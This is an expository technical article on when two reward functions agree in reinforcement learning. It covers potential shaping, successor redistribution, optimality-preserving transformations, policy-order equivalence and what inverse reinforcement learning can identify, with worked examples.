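# When Two Reward Functions Agree: Same Optimal Policies, Same Policy Ranking, Same Entropy-Regularized Policy, Same Trajectory Ordering

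## Rewards, policies and what it means for two rewards to agree

In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives an agent a number for each step it takes, and the agent learns to act so that the total is as large as possible. Designers use reward functions to specify tasks, and two different reward functions can specify the same task. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other changes leave the best behaviour the same but can change which of two worse behaviours ranks higher.

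Whether two rewards agree matters in reward shaping and reward learning. Designers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, which is called reward shaping, and they need to know that the additions have not changed the task. Researchers in reward learning infer a reward function from human behaviour or judgements, because for many tasks nobody can write a good one by hand. Many reward functions usually fit the same data equally well, so the researchers need to know whether the differences among them matter.

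Two rewards can agree in several senses. They may have the same optimal policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. They may rank all policies in the same order, not just the optimal ones. They may lead to the same entropy-regularized policy, which trades some reward for more random behaviour. Or they may rank individual courses of events in the same order. All of these definitions use the same mathematical model.

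### The model

A Markov decision process describes an agent that makes a sequence of choices. It has a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. The transition function τ gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s, and the start distribution μ₀ gives the probability of beginning in each state. The reward function R(s,a,s') is the number the agent receives for moving from s to s' by action a. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount γ, a number strictly between 0 and 1. Some processes have terminal states, which represent the end of an episode. An agent that enters one stays there forever and receives zero reward. The environment is everything in the process except the reward.

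A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. A trajectory ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is one complete course of events. Five quantities follow from these ingredients:

- The return is G(ξ) = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …, the total reward along one trajectory, with later rewards counting for less.
- The value function is V^π(s) = E[G(ξ)], averaged over trajectories that start in s and follow π. It is the return the agent can expect from s onwards.
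- The Q-function is Q^π(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S') + γV^π(S')], averaged over successor states S' with the probabilities in τ. It is the expected return from taking action a once and following π after that.
- The policy value is J(π) = E[V^π(S₀)], averaged over start states. It boils a whole policy down to one number.
- The optimal advantage function is A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), where Q* and V* are the Q-function and value function of an optimal policy. It measures how much worse an action is than the best action in that state if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

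Since V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over all actions a, the advantage A* is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest. A policy is optimal if and only if it takes only zero-advantage actions in every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that every optimal policy maximises J, but that a policy can also maximise J while taking suboptimal actions in states it never visits. When actions tie for best, there are several optimal policies, but they all have the same Q*, V* and A*.

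A process with a single decision is enough to show most of what follows. The agent starts in one state and picks one of three actions, with rewards R = (3, 2, 0). Each action ends the episode, so Q* = (3, 2, 0), V* = 3 and A* = (0, −1, −3). The only optimal policy always takes the first action. A policy that takes the three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ has J = 3p₁ + 2p₂, so choosing uniformly at random gives J = 5/3.

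### Agreement as a partition

Whether two reward functions agree depends on what is computed from them. Let f be any computation that takes a reward function and returns an object, such as Q*, A* or the set of optimal policies. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ agree with respect to f when f(R₁) = f(R₂). This relation divides all possible reward functions into classes of rewards that agree, a division that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) calls the invariance partition of f.

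In the one-decision example, the class of (3, 2, 0) depends on the choice of f. If f returns the set of optimal policies, the class contains every reward that is strictly highest for the first action, including (3, 0, 2) and (100, 1, 99). If f returns A*, the class contains only rewards of the form (3+k, 2+k, k), where k is any number. If f returns Q*, each action's average reward must stay the same.

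One partition is finer than another, and the second is coarser, if any two rewards that agree in the first also agree in the second. It is strictly finer if the reverse fails. Here the partition for Q* is strictly finer than the one for A*, because (3, 2, 0) and (2, 1, −1) have the same A* but different Q*. The partition for A* is strictly finer than the one for optimal policies, because (3, 2, 0) and (6, 4, 0) have the same optimal policy but different A*. Neither V* nor A* gives a finer partition than the other, because (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) have the same V* but different A*, while (3, 2, 0) and (2, 1, −1) have the same A* but different V*.

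Most such relations follow from a simple rule. If we can compute g(R) from f(R) alone, then f is finer than g, because f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). For example, V* is the maximum of Q* over actions in each state, A* is Q* minus V*, the optimal actions are those where A* is zero, and these actions determine the set of optimal policies. Any change to the reward that preserves Q* therefore also preserves V*, A*, the optimal actions and the set of optimal policies.

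The rule also implies that if Q* contains too little information about the reward for some purpose, so does anything computed from Q*.

### What data leave open and what a use can bear

The same partition is useful for reward learning because it can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, f is a source of data. A learning algorithm observes f(R), where R is the true reward and f(R) might be the behaviour of an expert. Even with unlimited data, the algorithm can learn only f(R), so it may settle on any R' with f(R') = f(R). The class of R is exactly the set of rewards that cannot be distinguished from R using this data.

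Let g map a reward to whatever it will be used to compute, such as an optimal policy. A learned reward R' is good enough if g(R') = g(R), where R is the true reward. The class of R under g is the set of rewards that could be learned in place of R without changing the result. The data suffice for this use, whatever the true reward is, exactly when f is finer than g.

Suppose an expert in the one-decision example always takes the first action, and the observer knows that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. The observer can conclude that the first action is the only optimal one, but this is true under both (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2). If the true reward is (3, 2, 0) and an algorithm learns (3, 0, 2), it will still choose the first action, but anyone who uses the learned reward to compare "always take the second action" with "always take the third" will rank them in the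 wrong order. Data that revealed A* would have prevented this error.

Both readings assume unlimited data and a correct account of how the data arise. Skalse and colleagues list these among the limits of their analysis, since real data sets are finite and human demonstrations are rarely optimal or random in the way a model specifies. The partitions therefore give an upper limit on what any algorithm can be sure of from a given kind of data, and an actual algorithm may do worse.

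### Three changes to a reward

A class of rewards is easier to work with when described by one member and the changes that keep it in the class. Potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling are common examples of such changes.

Potential shaping was developed in response to a known failure of reward design. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen simplifies the problem to a row of states without discounting. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step forward adds a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back together give 2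 − 1 = 1, so an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal.

The repair is to take the bonus back when the agent retreats. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed choosing a number Φ(s), the potential, for each state and adding the discounted difference in potential to the reward of each step:

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

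If the potential rises by 3 with each state in the row, a step forward still earns the bonus but a step back now loses it, so the round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

Shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged because the intermediate potentials cancel along any trajectory. Over the first two steps, the added terms sum to γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), and over n steps they sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Because Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, so the return falls by Φ(s₀). The policy does not affect the start state, so the expected return falls by the same amount for every policy. By the same argument, V^π(s) and Q^π(s,a) both fall by Φ(s) for every policy π, so the advantage, Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), is unchanged.

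The reward in terminal states has to remain zero, and shaping would change it to (γ − 1)Φ(s), so Skalse and colleagues require Φ to be zero there. As a result, adding the same constant c to every reward is a case of shaping in a process without terminal states, with Φ(s) = −c/(1−γ) everywhere, but generally not in a process that has them. There, a small bonus for every step before termination can make it worthwhile to delay termination.

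Successor redistribution, which Skalse and colleagues introduced under the name S'-redistribution, changes how much reward each successor state brings while keeping the average. Two rewards differ by it when, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s,a,S')] = E[R₂(s,a,S')]

with S' again following the probabilities in τ. Suppose that the second action in the example leads to one of two terminal states with equal probability and pays 2 in either case. One may replace these payments with 5 and −1. The reward of a transition that has probability zero can change to anything at all. Optimal policies stay the same because the formula for Q^π contains the reward only through this average, so the Q-function of every policy stays the same too. The converse also holds. Rearranging the formula gives E[R(s,a,S')] = Q^π(s,a) − γE[V^π(S')], and everything on the right follows from Q^π and π, so two rewards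 with the same Q-function must have the same averages.

This change is possible only because R may depend on the successor state. Many authors write the reward as R(s,a), and Skalse and Abate observe that this loses no generality in a single environment, because replacing each reward with its average over successor states leaves J and Q* unchanged. However, the average depends on τ, so a different τ would require a different replacement.

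Positive scaling multiplies the whole reward by a constant c > 0. This also multiplies every return, and therefore J, V, Q and A*, by c, so whatever was largest stays largest. The constant must be positive because zero would make all policies equally good and a negative constant would make the best policy the worst.

Applied to the one-decision example, the changes give these results:

| Reward | Q* | V* | A* |
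|---|---|---|---|
| Original, R = (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | (0, −1, −3) |
| Shaping with Φ = 1 at the start | (2, 1, −1) | 2 | (0, −1, −3) |
| Redistribution, second action pays 5 or −1 | (3, 2, 0) | 3 | (0, −1, −3) |
| Scaling by 2 | (6, 4, 0) | 6 | (0, −2, −6) |

If the potential at the start is 3 instead of 1, the shaped reward is (0, −1, −3), which equals A*. This happens because shaping with Φ = V* gives each state and action the average reward E[R(s,a,S') + γV*(S')] − V*(s), which is the definition of A*(s,a). It follows that two rewards have the same A* exactly when shaping and successor redistribution can turn one into the other. Neither change affects A*, so rewards connected this way have the same A*. Conversely, if two rewards have the same A*, shaping each with its own V* gives two rewards with the same average for every state and action. These differ only by redistribution,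 so we can turn the first original reward into the second by shaping it, redistributing, and then undoing the second reward's shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the advantage function of any fixed policy.

### One environment or all of them

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling may lead to suboptimal policies unless one knows more about the process. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened this result by showing that shaping can remain the only safe addition to a reward even when certain transitions are known to be impossible. Successor redistribution is not a counterexample, because it fits one particular τ and can fail under another.

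Until the section on uses, the two rewards being compared always share one environment, with the same states, actions, τ, μ₀ and γ. Fixing the environment makes many more changes to the reward safe, and the question becomes how to classify them. Skalse and colleagues worked out the permitted changes for a long list of objects, but left open which changes preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate include the answer in a treatment that draws on four earlier conference papers. With the environment fixed, even the change from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 0, 2) keeps the optimal policy. No combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling produces this change, but it belongs to a wider family called the optimality-preserving transformations.

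## Having the same optimal policies

If we use a reward function only to find an optimal policy, we must decide how its set of optimal policies should relate to a replacement's before we can work out which replacements are safe. If each state has a single best action under each reward, each set contains one policy, so the sets are either equal or disjoint. If actions tie, the sets can also overlap without being equal.

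### Overlap, containment and equality

Let Opt(R) be the set of optimal policies under R. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ can agree about optimal policies in three ways:

- Overlap: at least one policy is optimal under both rewards.
- Containment: every policy that is optimal under R₂ is also optimal under R₁.
- Equality: Opt(R₁) = Opt(R₂).

Overlap is the weakest relation, and it does not sort rewards into classes because it is not transitive. Every policy is optimal under the zero reward, so the zero reward overlaps with every other reward, including (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3), which have no optimal policy in common. Overlap also guarantees little in practice, since an algorithm that receives the zero reward may return any policy.

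Suppose that R₁ is the true reward and that an algorithm optimizes R₂, returning an arbitrary policy in Opt(R₂). That policy is guaranteed to be optimal under R₁ exactly when Opt(R₂) is contained in Opt(R₁). For example, if the true reward is (3, 3, 0), an algorithm that optimizes (3, 2, 0) will choose the first action, which is one of the two best. If the true reward is (3, 2, 0) and the algorithm optimizes (3, 3, 0), it may choose the second action, which is suboptimal. Containment is transitive but not symmetric, so it does not produce equivalence classes either.

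We call two reward functions optimal-policy equivalent when their sets of optimal policies are equal, meaning that each set contains the other. This condition is stronger than an optimizer needs, because it also preserves ties. Ties matter if someone wants to choose among the optimal policies by another criterion, such as cost. If (3, 2, 0) replaced (3, 3, 0), they would not learn that the second action was also optimal.

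We can check all three relations state by state. Let O(s) be the set of optimal actions in s, those with A*(s,a) = 0. The optimal policies are those that choose only from O(s) in every state, and the choice in one state does not restrict the choice in another. Two rewards therefore overlap exactly when O₁(s) and O₂(s) have an action in common in every state. Opt(R₂) is contained in Opt(R₁) exactly when O₂(s) is contained in O₁(s) in every state. If some action in O₂(s) were missing from O₁(s), a policy that took it in s and acted optimally under R₂ elsewhere would be optimal under R₂ but not under R₁.

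So Opt(R₁) = Opt(R₂) exactly when A₁* and A₂* are zero for the same actions in every state. The sizes of the negative advantages don't matter.

We can also use this to count the classes. O(s) can be any non-empty set of actions, so there are 2^|A| − 1 possibilities in each state and, if there are no terminal states, (2^|A| − 1)^|S| classes in total. Each combination occurs for some reward. If the chosen actions have reward 0 and all others have reward −1, then V* is zero everywhere and A* equals the reward. For example, an environment with two states and two actions has only nine classes, despite having infinitely many reward functions.

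### Choosing a new value function

The condition on A* is exact, but it does not show how to construct the other members of a class. For this, Skalse and colleagues define the optimality-preserving transformation. R₂ results from R₁ by such a transformation if there is a function Ψ from states to numbers such that, for every state s and action a,

E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality if and only if A₁*(s,a) = 0.

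Here Ψ is the new reward's value function. The left-hand side is the value of taking action a once, if Ψ gives the value of the next state. The inequality means that no action is worth more than Ψ(s), and only the old optimal actions are worth exactly that much.

We can construct such a reward by choosing any number Ψ(s) for each state, with Ψ zero in terminal states. Each action that was optimal under the old reward gets an average reward of Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')], and every other action gets any average below its own value of this expression. The rewards for individual successor states can be anything that gives these averages. In the one-decision example, Ψ = 3 at the start allows the rewards (3, 0, 2), and Ψ = −5 allows (−5, −6, −100).

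These transformations produce exactly the rewards with the same optimal policies. The proof by Skalse and colleagues relies on the Bellman optimality equation, which V* satisfies for any reward R:

V*(s) = max over a of E[R(s,a,S') + γV*(S')]

An agent in state s does best by taking the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. No other function satisfies this equation. Suppose two functions did, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. The right-hand sides would then differ by at most γD, so D ≤ γD. Since γ is below 1, D must be zero.

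Now suppose that R₂ and Ψ meet the condition. Every state has at least one action with A₁*(s,a) = 0, so the largest value of the left-hand side in each state is exactly Ψ(s). Ψ therefore satisfies the Bellman optimality equation for R₂, so Ψ = V₂*. The left-hand side is then Q₂*(s,a), which equals V₂*(s) exactly when A₂*(s,a) = 0. By the condition, it also equals V₂*(s) exactly when A₁*(s,a) = 0. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal actions and the same optimal policies.

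For the converse, suppose R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies, and choose Ψ = V₂*. The left-hand side is again Q₂*(s,a), which is at most V₂*(s) and equals it exactly when A₂*(s,a) = 0. By assumption, these are the actions for which A₁*(s,a) = 0, so the condition holds.

The proof also shows how much freedom the transformation allows. The gap between the two sides of the inequality is −A₂*(s,a), so anyone who picks Ψ and the gaps is picking a new value function and a new advantage function. The three simpler changes allow much less:

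| Change to the reward | New V* | New A* |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping with Φ | V* − Φ | unchanged |
| Successor redistribution | unchanged | unchanged |
| Positive scaling by c | cV* | cA* |
| Optimality-preserving transformation | any function Ψ | any function that is zero for the same actions and negative for the rest |

In each of the first three rows, the new A* is zero for the same actions as the old one, so these changes are special cases of the fourth.

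Skalse and Abate point out that any optimality-preserving transformation can be undone by another, and that applying two in a row is also an optimality-preserving transformation. They claim in the proof that the rewards before and after a transformation have the same A*. This is too strong, because (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2) have the same optimal policies but different advantages. The conclusion still holds, because the argument only requires A* to be zero for the same actions.

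Here, an "optimality-preserving" transformation only has to preserve the optimal policies of the particular reward it starts from, in one environment. Jenner and colleagues use the name more strictly, for a term that can be added to any reward, in any environment compatible with what is known about the transitions, without changing the optimal policies. The step from (3, 2, 0) to (3, 0, 2) meets the first definition but not the second. It adds (0, −2, 2), and adding the same term to (0, 1, 0) gives (0, −1, 2), which changes the best action from the second to the third.

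### Same optimal policy, different ranking

An environment with two states shows how different two equivalent rewards can be. In each state, the agent can stay where it is or go to the other state. Both actions always succeed, and the discount is γ = 0.5. Under R₁, staying in s₂ pays 1 and everything else pays 0, so the optimal policy is to go to s₂ and stay there. Staying in s₂ forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. Starting from s₁ delays these rewards by one step, which halves their value, so V₁* = (1, 2).

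To construct R₂, choose the new value function Ψ = (10, 0). Going from s₁ and staying in s₂ were optimal, so their rewards follow from Ψ:

- Going from s₁ must pay Ψ(s₁) − γΨ(s₂) = 10 − 0 = 10.
- Staying in s₂ must pay Ψ(s₂) − γΨ(s₂) = 0.

The other two actions only have to pay less than a certain amount:

- Staying in s₁ must pay less than 10 − 5 = 5, so let it pay 0.
- Going from s₂ must pay less than 0 − 5 = −5, so let it pay −6.

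This gives the following values:

| Action | R₁ | Q₁* | A₁* | R₂ | Q₂* | A₂* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in s₁ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Go from s₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in s₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go from s₂ | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −6 | −1 | −1 |

Both advantage functions are zero for going from s₁ and staying in s₂, and negative for the other two actions. The rewards therefore have the same single optimal policy. No combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling can turn one reward into the other, because these changes can only multiply every entry of A* by the same constant. Here one negative entry has become 10 times as large and the other has shrunk by a third.

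Now suppose that the agent is equally likely to start in either state, and compare two policies that are not optimal. Under R₁, "always stay" collects 2 if it starts in s₂ and nothing if it starts in s₁, so its value is 1. "Always go" never stays in s₂, so its value is 0. Under R₂, "always stay" collects nothing from either state. "Always go" collects 10 and −6 in turn, which gives V(s₁) = 10 + ½V(s₂) and V(s₂) = −6 + ½V(s₁). The solution is V(s₁) = 28/3 and V(s₂) = −4/3, with an average of 4. The complete list of deterministic policies is:

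| Policy | J under R₁ | J under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Go from s₁, stay in s₂ | 1.5 | 5 |
| Always stay | 1 | 0 |
| Always go | 0 | 4 |
| Stay in s₁, go from s₂ | 0 | −3 |

The advantages explain why the two middle policies change places. Shaping with Φ = V* turns the average reward into A* and lowers every policy's value by the optimal value, so a policy's original value is the optimal value plus the expected discounted sum of the advantages of its actions. "Always stay" makes its mistake in s₁, and "always go" makes its mistake in s₂. With a uniform start, the expected discounted number of mistakes is exactly 1 for each. Under R₁, a mistake lowers the value by 0.5 for "always stay" and 1.5 for "always go", so "always stay" is better. Under R₂, the losses are 5 and 1, so "always go" is better. An optimality-preserving transformation can set these losses to any positive numbers, so it preserves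 the best policy but not the order of the others.

This matters when an algorithm does not reach the optimum. If an algorithm can only choose between the two middle policies, under R₂ it will pick "always go", the policy with the lowest possible value under R₁. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that practical reinforcement learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the entire policy order.

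Whether R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal policies also depends on the discount factor γ. Under R₂, an agent should leave s₂ if γ is above 0.6, because the discounted reward of 10 for returning then outweighs the −6 for leaving. Under R₁, it should stay in s₂ whatever the value of γ.

Skalse and Abate show that every environment where the agent has a choice to make, except one with a single state and two actions, has rewards with the same optimal policies but different policy orders. With one state and two actions, either one action is better or the two are tied, and this determines the order of all policies. In all other cases, there are finitely many sets of optimal policies but infinitely many policy orders, so some rewards with the same optimal policies must have different orders. For example, the rewards (3, x, 0) for three actions, with x between 0 and 3, all have the same optimal policy,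 but each ranks the second action equal to a different mixture of the other two, which takes the first action with probability x/3.

In some cases that depend on exact ties, the optimal policies do determine the order of all policies. If the first two of three actions are tied for best, every reward in the class has the form (k+d, k+d, k) with d > 0, and a policy is better the less often it takes the third action. If all actions are optimal in every state, all policies are tied.

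### What an optimal expert reveals

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. The simplest assumption is that the expert's policy is optimal. Suppose that an observer sees an expert in the two-state environment go from s₁ and stay in s₂, and knows the transitions and the discount. Let the unknown rewards be w for staying in s₁, x for going from s₁, y for staying in s₂ and z for going from s₂. The expert's policy is worth 2y from s₂ and x + y from s₁. If it is the only optimal policy, the other action in each state must be worth less:

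- Staying in s₁: w + ½(x + y) < x + y, or w < (x + y)/2.
- Going from s₂: z + ½(x + y) < 2y, or z < (3y − x)/2.

R₁ = (0, 0, 1, 0) and R₂ = (0, 10, 0, −6) both satisfy these inequalities. The two inequalities constrain four unknowns, and their solutions are exactly the class that the optimality-preserving transformations generate. If the expert sometimes stayed in s₁ as well, the first inequality would become the equation w = (x + y)/2, so a tie narrows down the reward more than a strict preference does.

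These conclusions depend on two assumptions. The first, as in the one-decision example, is that the expert takes every optimal action with positive probability. Skalse and colleagues call such a policy maximally supportive. The second is that the expert's policy depends only on which actions are optimal. Without this, an expert could in theory encode the entire reward function in the decimal digits of its probability of choosing one of two tied actions. Skalse and colleagues make the second assumption to rule out such pathological schemes, and they note that the assumption appears to be common.

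The first assumption is more demanding, because an expert with two equally good routes to work may always take the same one. If the observer allows for this, an action the expert never takes could still be optimal, and the two strict inequalities become w ≤ (x + y)/2 and z ≤ (3y − x)/2. Setting all four rewards to zero now satisfies both. The same problem arises in general, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues credit this observation to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper introduced inverse reinforcement learning as a formal problem. Without the first assumption, a reward is compatible with the observations whenever the expert's policy is optimal under it. The true reward and a compatible one are then certain only to share at least one optimal policy. Sharing an optimal policy is not an equivalence relation, so this case does not fit the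 framework of classes and transformations.

Skalse and Abate suppose that the expert follows a fixed rule that maps each reward to a non-empty set of optimal actions in each state, and that the observer knows the rule and sees these sets. They prove that if the rule ever omits an optimal action, the observations cannot always determine the set of optimal policies.

The proof uses a chain of rewards. Let R₁ be a reward for which the rule omits an optimal action, and let R₂ be a reward whose optimal actions are exactly those the expert takes under R₁. Such a reward exists because every combination of optimal actions occurs for some reward. If the expert takes all of the optimal actions under R₂, it behaves the same under R₁ and R₂, although their optimal policies differ. If it takes only some of them, let R₃ be a reward whose optimal actions are exactly those the expert takes under R₂, and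 the same argument applies. The sets of optimal actions shrink at every step and can never be empty, so the chain must end with two rewards that the observer cannot tell apart.

For example, suppose the expert in the one-decision problem takes the first two actions under (1, 1, 1) and only the first under (1, 1, 0). Under the next reward in the chain, (1, 0, 0), the expert has to take the first action. The expert behaves the same way under (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), but the second action is optimal only under (1, 1, 0).

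How serious this is depends on whether the observer needs exactly the true reward's optimal policies or only a subset of them. Skalse and Abate require the exact set, and they conclude that assuming a maximally supportive optimal expert is not robust to any error. If the expert behaves differently under some reward, the observer will infer the wrong set of optimal actions. Skalse and colleagues describe the consequences as mild when the aim is to compute a policy. If the expert is optimal but omits some optimal actions, an observer who assumes that it takes all of them will infer too few optimal actions, but never a suboptimal one. The inferred reward's optimal policies are then all optimal under the true reward, so optimizing the inferred reward still gives an optimal policy. But this applies only to omissions. If the expert sometimes takes a suboptimal action, the observer will infer that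 this action is optimal, and some of the inferred reward's optimal policies will be suboptimal under the true reward.

### States the expert never visits

So far the observer has seen the expert's policy in every state, but real demonstrations are usually trajectories, which show only what the expert does in the states it visits. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem to this case. The observer learns O(s) only for visited states, and the compatible rewards are those that satisfy the inequality for some Ψ and some non-empty set of optimal actions in each unvisited state. The earlier proof still works because it only requires at least one optimal action in every state.

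Rewards in unvisited states still cannot change independently of all the others. Suppose that the agent in the two-state environment always starts in s₂ and that the true reward is R₁. The expert stays in s₂ forever, so the observer never sees what it would do in s₁. If the reward for staying in s₁ changes from 0 to 1,000, the value of s₁ becomes 2,000. Going there from s₂ then has a discounted return of 1,000, while staying in s₂ has a return of only 2. The changed reward is therefore incompatible with the observed behavior, unless the reward for going from s₂ to s₁ is also lowered below −998, which makes the return from going less than 2.

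The demonstrations therefore restrict only the sum of the reward for going to s₁ and the discounted value of being there. A reward function that raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount explains the expert's behaviour equally well.

Trajectories are still enough to compute a policy that maximizes J for the same start distribution, if the expert is optimal and maximally supportive. The learned reward has the same optimal actions as the true reward in every visited state, and these actions never lead to an unvisited state. An agent that optimizes the learned reward will therefore remain among the visited states and act optimally there. Its behaviour elsewhere may be arbitrarily bad under the true reward. In the example, the agent will stay in s₂ as the expert did, but if something moves it to s₁, it may stay there forever and receive no reward.

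## Ranking all policies in the same order

If an algorithm may not find the best policy, how a reward ranks the other policies matters. Two rewards are policy-order equivalent if J₁(π) < J₁(π') exactly when J₂(π) < J₂(π'), for every pair of policies π and π'. This includes stochastic policies, which choose some of their actions at random.

Stochastic policies make this condition much stricter. In the one-decision example, (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) rank the three deterministic policies in the same order, from the first action down to the third. But they rank "always take the second action" differently against an even mix of the first and third actions. The mix is worth 1.5 under both rewards, while the second action is worth 2 under (3, 2, 0) and only 1 under (3, 1, 0).

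From the order of the deterministic policies, we can learn only that the second action's reward lies between the other two. We can tell where it lies from which random mixes of the other two actions tie with it, so the full order depends on the relative sizes of the differences between rewards. Agents do follow such mixes in training, since they usually have to try actions at random to learn their rewards.

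### The theorem and its proof

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling can turn one into the other. They assume finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can reach every state from some possible start state. The theorem would fail without the reachability assumption, because any change to the rewards in a state that no policy reaches leaves J the same. We can meet this assumption by deleting such states.

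One direction of the equivalence is that reward functions differing only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling rank all policies in the same order. Shaping shifts J by the same amount for every policy, redistribution does not change it, and scaling multiplies it by a positive constant. Any combination therefore gives J₂ = cJ₁ + b with c > 0, which preserves the order.

For the converse, we first separate the part of J that depends on the policy from the part that depends on the reward. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted expected number of times it takes each action in each state:

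η^π(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

Each time the agent takes action a in state s, it receives r(s,a) = E[R(s,a,S')] on average. Summing over all states and actions gives

J(π) = Σ η^π(s,a) r(s,a)

so J is a linear function of the occupancy measure. In the one-decision example, η is (p₁, p₂, p₃) and J = 3p₁ + 2p₂.

An agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there, so every occupancy measure satisfies one equation for each state s:

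Σₐ η(s,a) = μ₀(s) + γ Σ τ(s | s',a') η(s',a')

The left side is the discounted number of visits to s. The right side counts starts in s and arrivals by transition, summed over all s' and a'. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the occupancy measure of the policy that takes a in s with probability η(s,a) / Ση(s,a'), because the equations have only one solution once we fix the action probabilities.

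The possible occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, the counterpart of a polygon in any number of dimensions. Each occupancy measure has |S||A| coordinates, not counting terminal states, and satisfies |S| independent equations, so the polytope has at most |S|(|A|−1) dimensions. It has exactly that many because the uniformly random policy takes every action in every state with positive probability. All coordinates of that policy's occupancy measure are positive, so a small enough step from it in any direction the equations allow leads to another occupancy measure. In the one-decision example, the polytope is a triangle with a deterministic policy at each corner.

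A weighted average of two occupancy measures satisfies the same equations, so it is also the occupancy measure of some policy. For every reward, that policy's value is the same weighted average of the two original policies' values. Averaging the action probabilities generally gives a different policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a hallway. If we average the probabilities of "always go left" and "always go right", the agent chooses its direction at random at every step, whereas an agent that tosses one coin at the start keeps going the same way. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot depend on the coin toss, but some such policy has the same discounted frequencies as the coin-tossing agent, and therefore the same J, because J depends only on those frequencies.

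Suppose that R₁ and R₂ put all policies in the same order. If all policies tie, then J₂ = J₁ + b for some constant b. Otherwise, let π⁺ be a best policy and π⁻ a worst one. For any policy π, J₁(π) lies some fraction λ of the way from J₁(π⁻) to J₁(π⁺). Some policy has an occupancy measure equal to λ times that of π⁺ plus 1 − λ times that of π⁻, so it ties with π under R₁. The two policies must also tie under R₂, so J₂(π) lies the same fraction of the way from J₂(π⁻) to J₂(π⁺). Hence J₂ = cJ₁ + b, where c is the range of J₂ divided by the range of J₁. Skalse and Abate assert this step without argument. This is the step that needs stochastic policies, as the example of (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) shows.

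It remains to find out which changes to the reward can produce this equation. Let D = R₂ − cR₁. The value of every policy under D is J₂(π) − cJ₁(π) = b. A policy's value is also the optimal value plus the expected discounted sum of the advantages of its actions. Since the optimal value under D is b too, the sum must be zero:

Σ η^π(s,a) A_D*(s,a) = 0 for every policy π

For the uniformly random policy, every η^π(s,a) is positive. The optimal advantage A_D* is never positive, so it must be zero everywhere. The zero reward has the same optimal advantage, and rewards with the same A* differ only by shaping and redistribution, so D is a shaping term plus a term that averages to zero over next states for each state and action. Since R₂ = cR₁ + D, we can obtain R₂ from R₁ by scaling by c, shaping and redistributing, which completes the proof.

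### How much of the reward the order ignores

A reward is trivial if every policy has the same value under it, as with D. The last step of the proof shows that the trivial rewards are exactly those that shaping and redistribution can produce from the zero reward. A trivial reward can still vary across states and actions. In the two-state environment with γ = 0.5, suppose that staying in s₁ gives a reward of 2, going from s₁ gives 4, staying in s₂ gives 0 and going from s₂ gives −2. Every policy then has value 4 from s₁ and 0 from s₂.

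We can count how many dimensions of a reward function affect the order. With three nonterminal states and two actions, R(s,a,s') has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 entries. Redistribution can change the three entries for each state-action pair as long as their average stays the same, which leaves two free numbers for each of the six pairs, or 12 in total. Shaping adds one free number per state, or 3 more. These changes do not overlap, because redistribution never changes a value function and shaping with a nonzero Φ always does. So 15 of the 18 dimensions do not affect the ranking, and the other three match the dimension of the polytope, 3 × (2 − 1).

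Scaling removes one more degree of freedom. It can change the length of a vector in these three dimensions but not its direction, so each non-trivial order corresponds to a point on a sphere. The share of reward dimensions that don't affect the order grows with the number of states. With ten states and four actions, it is 370 out of 400.

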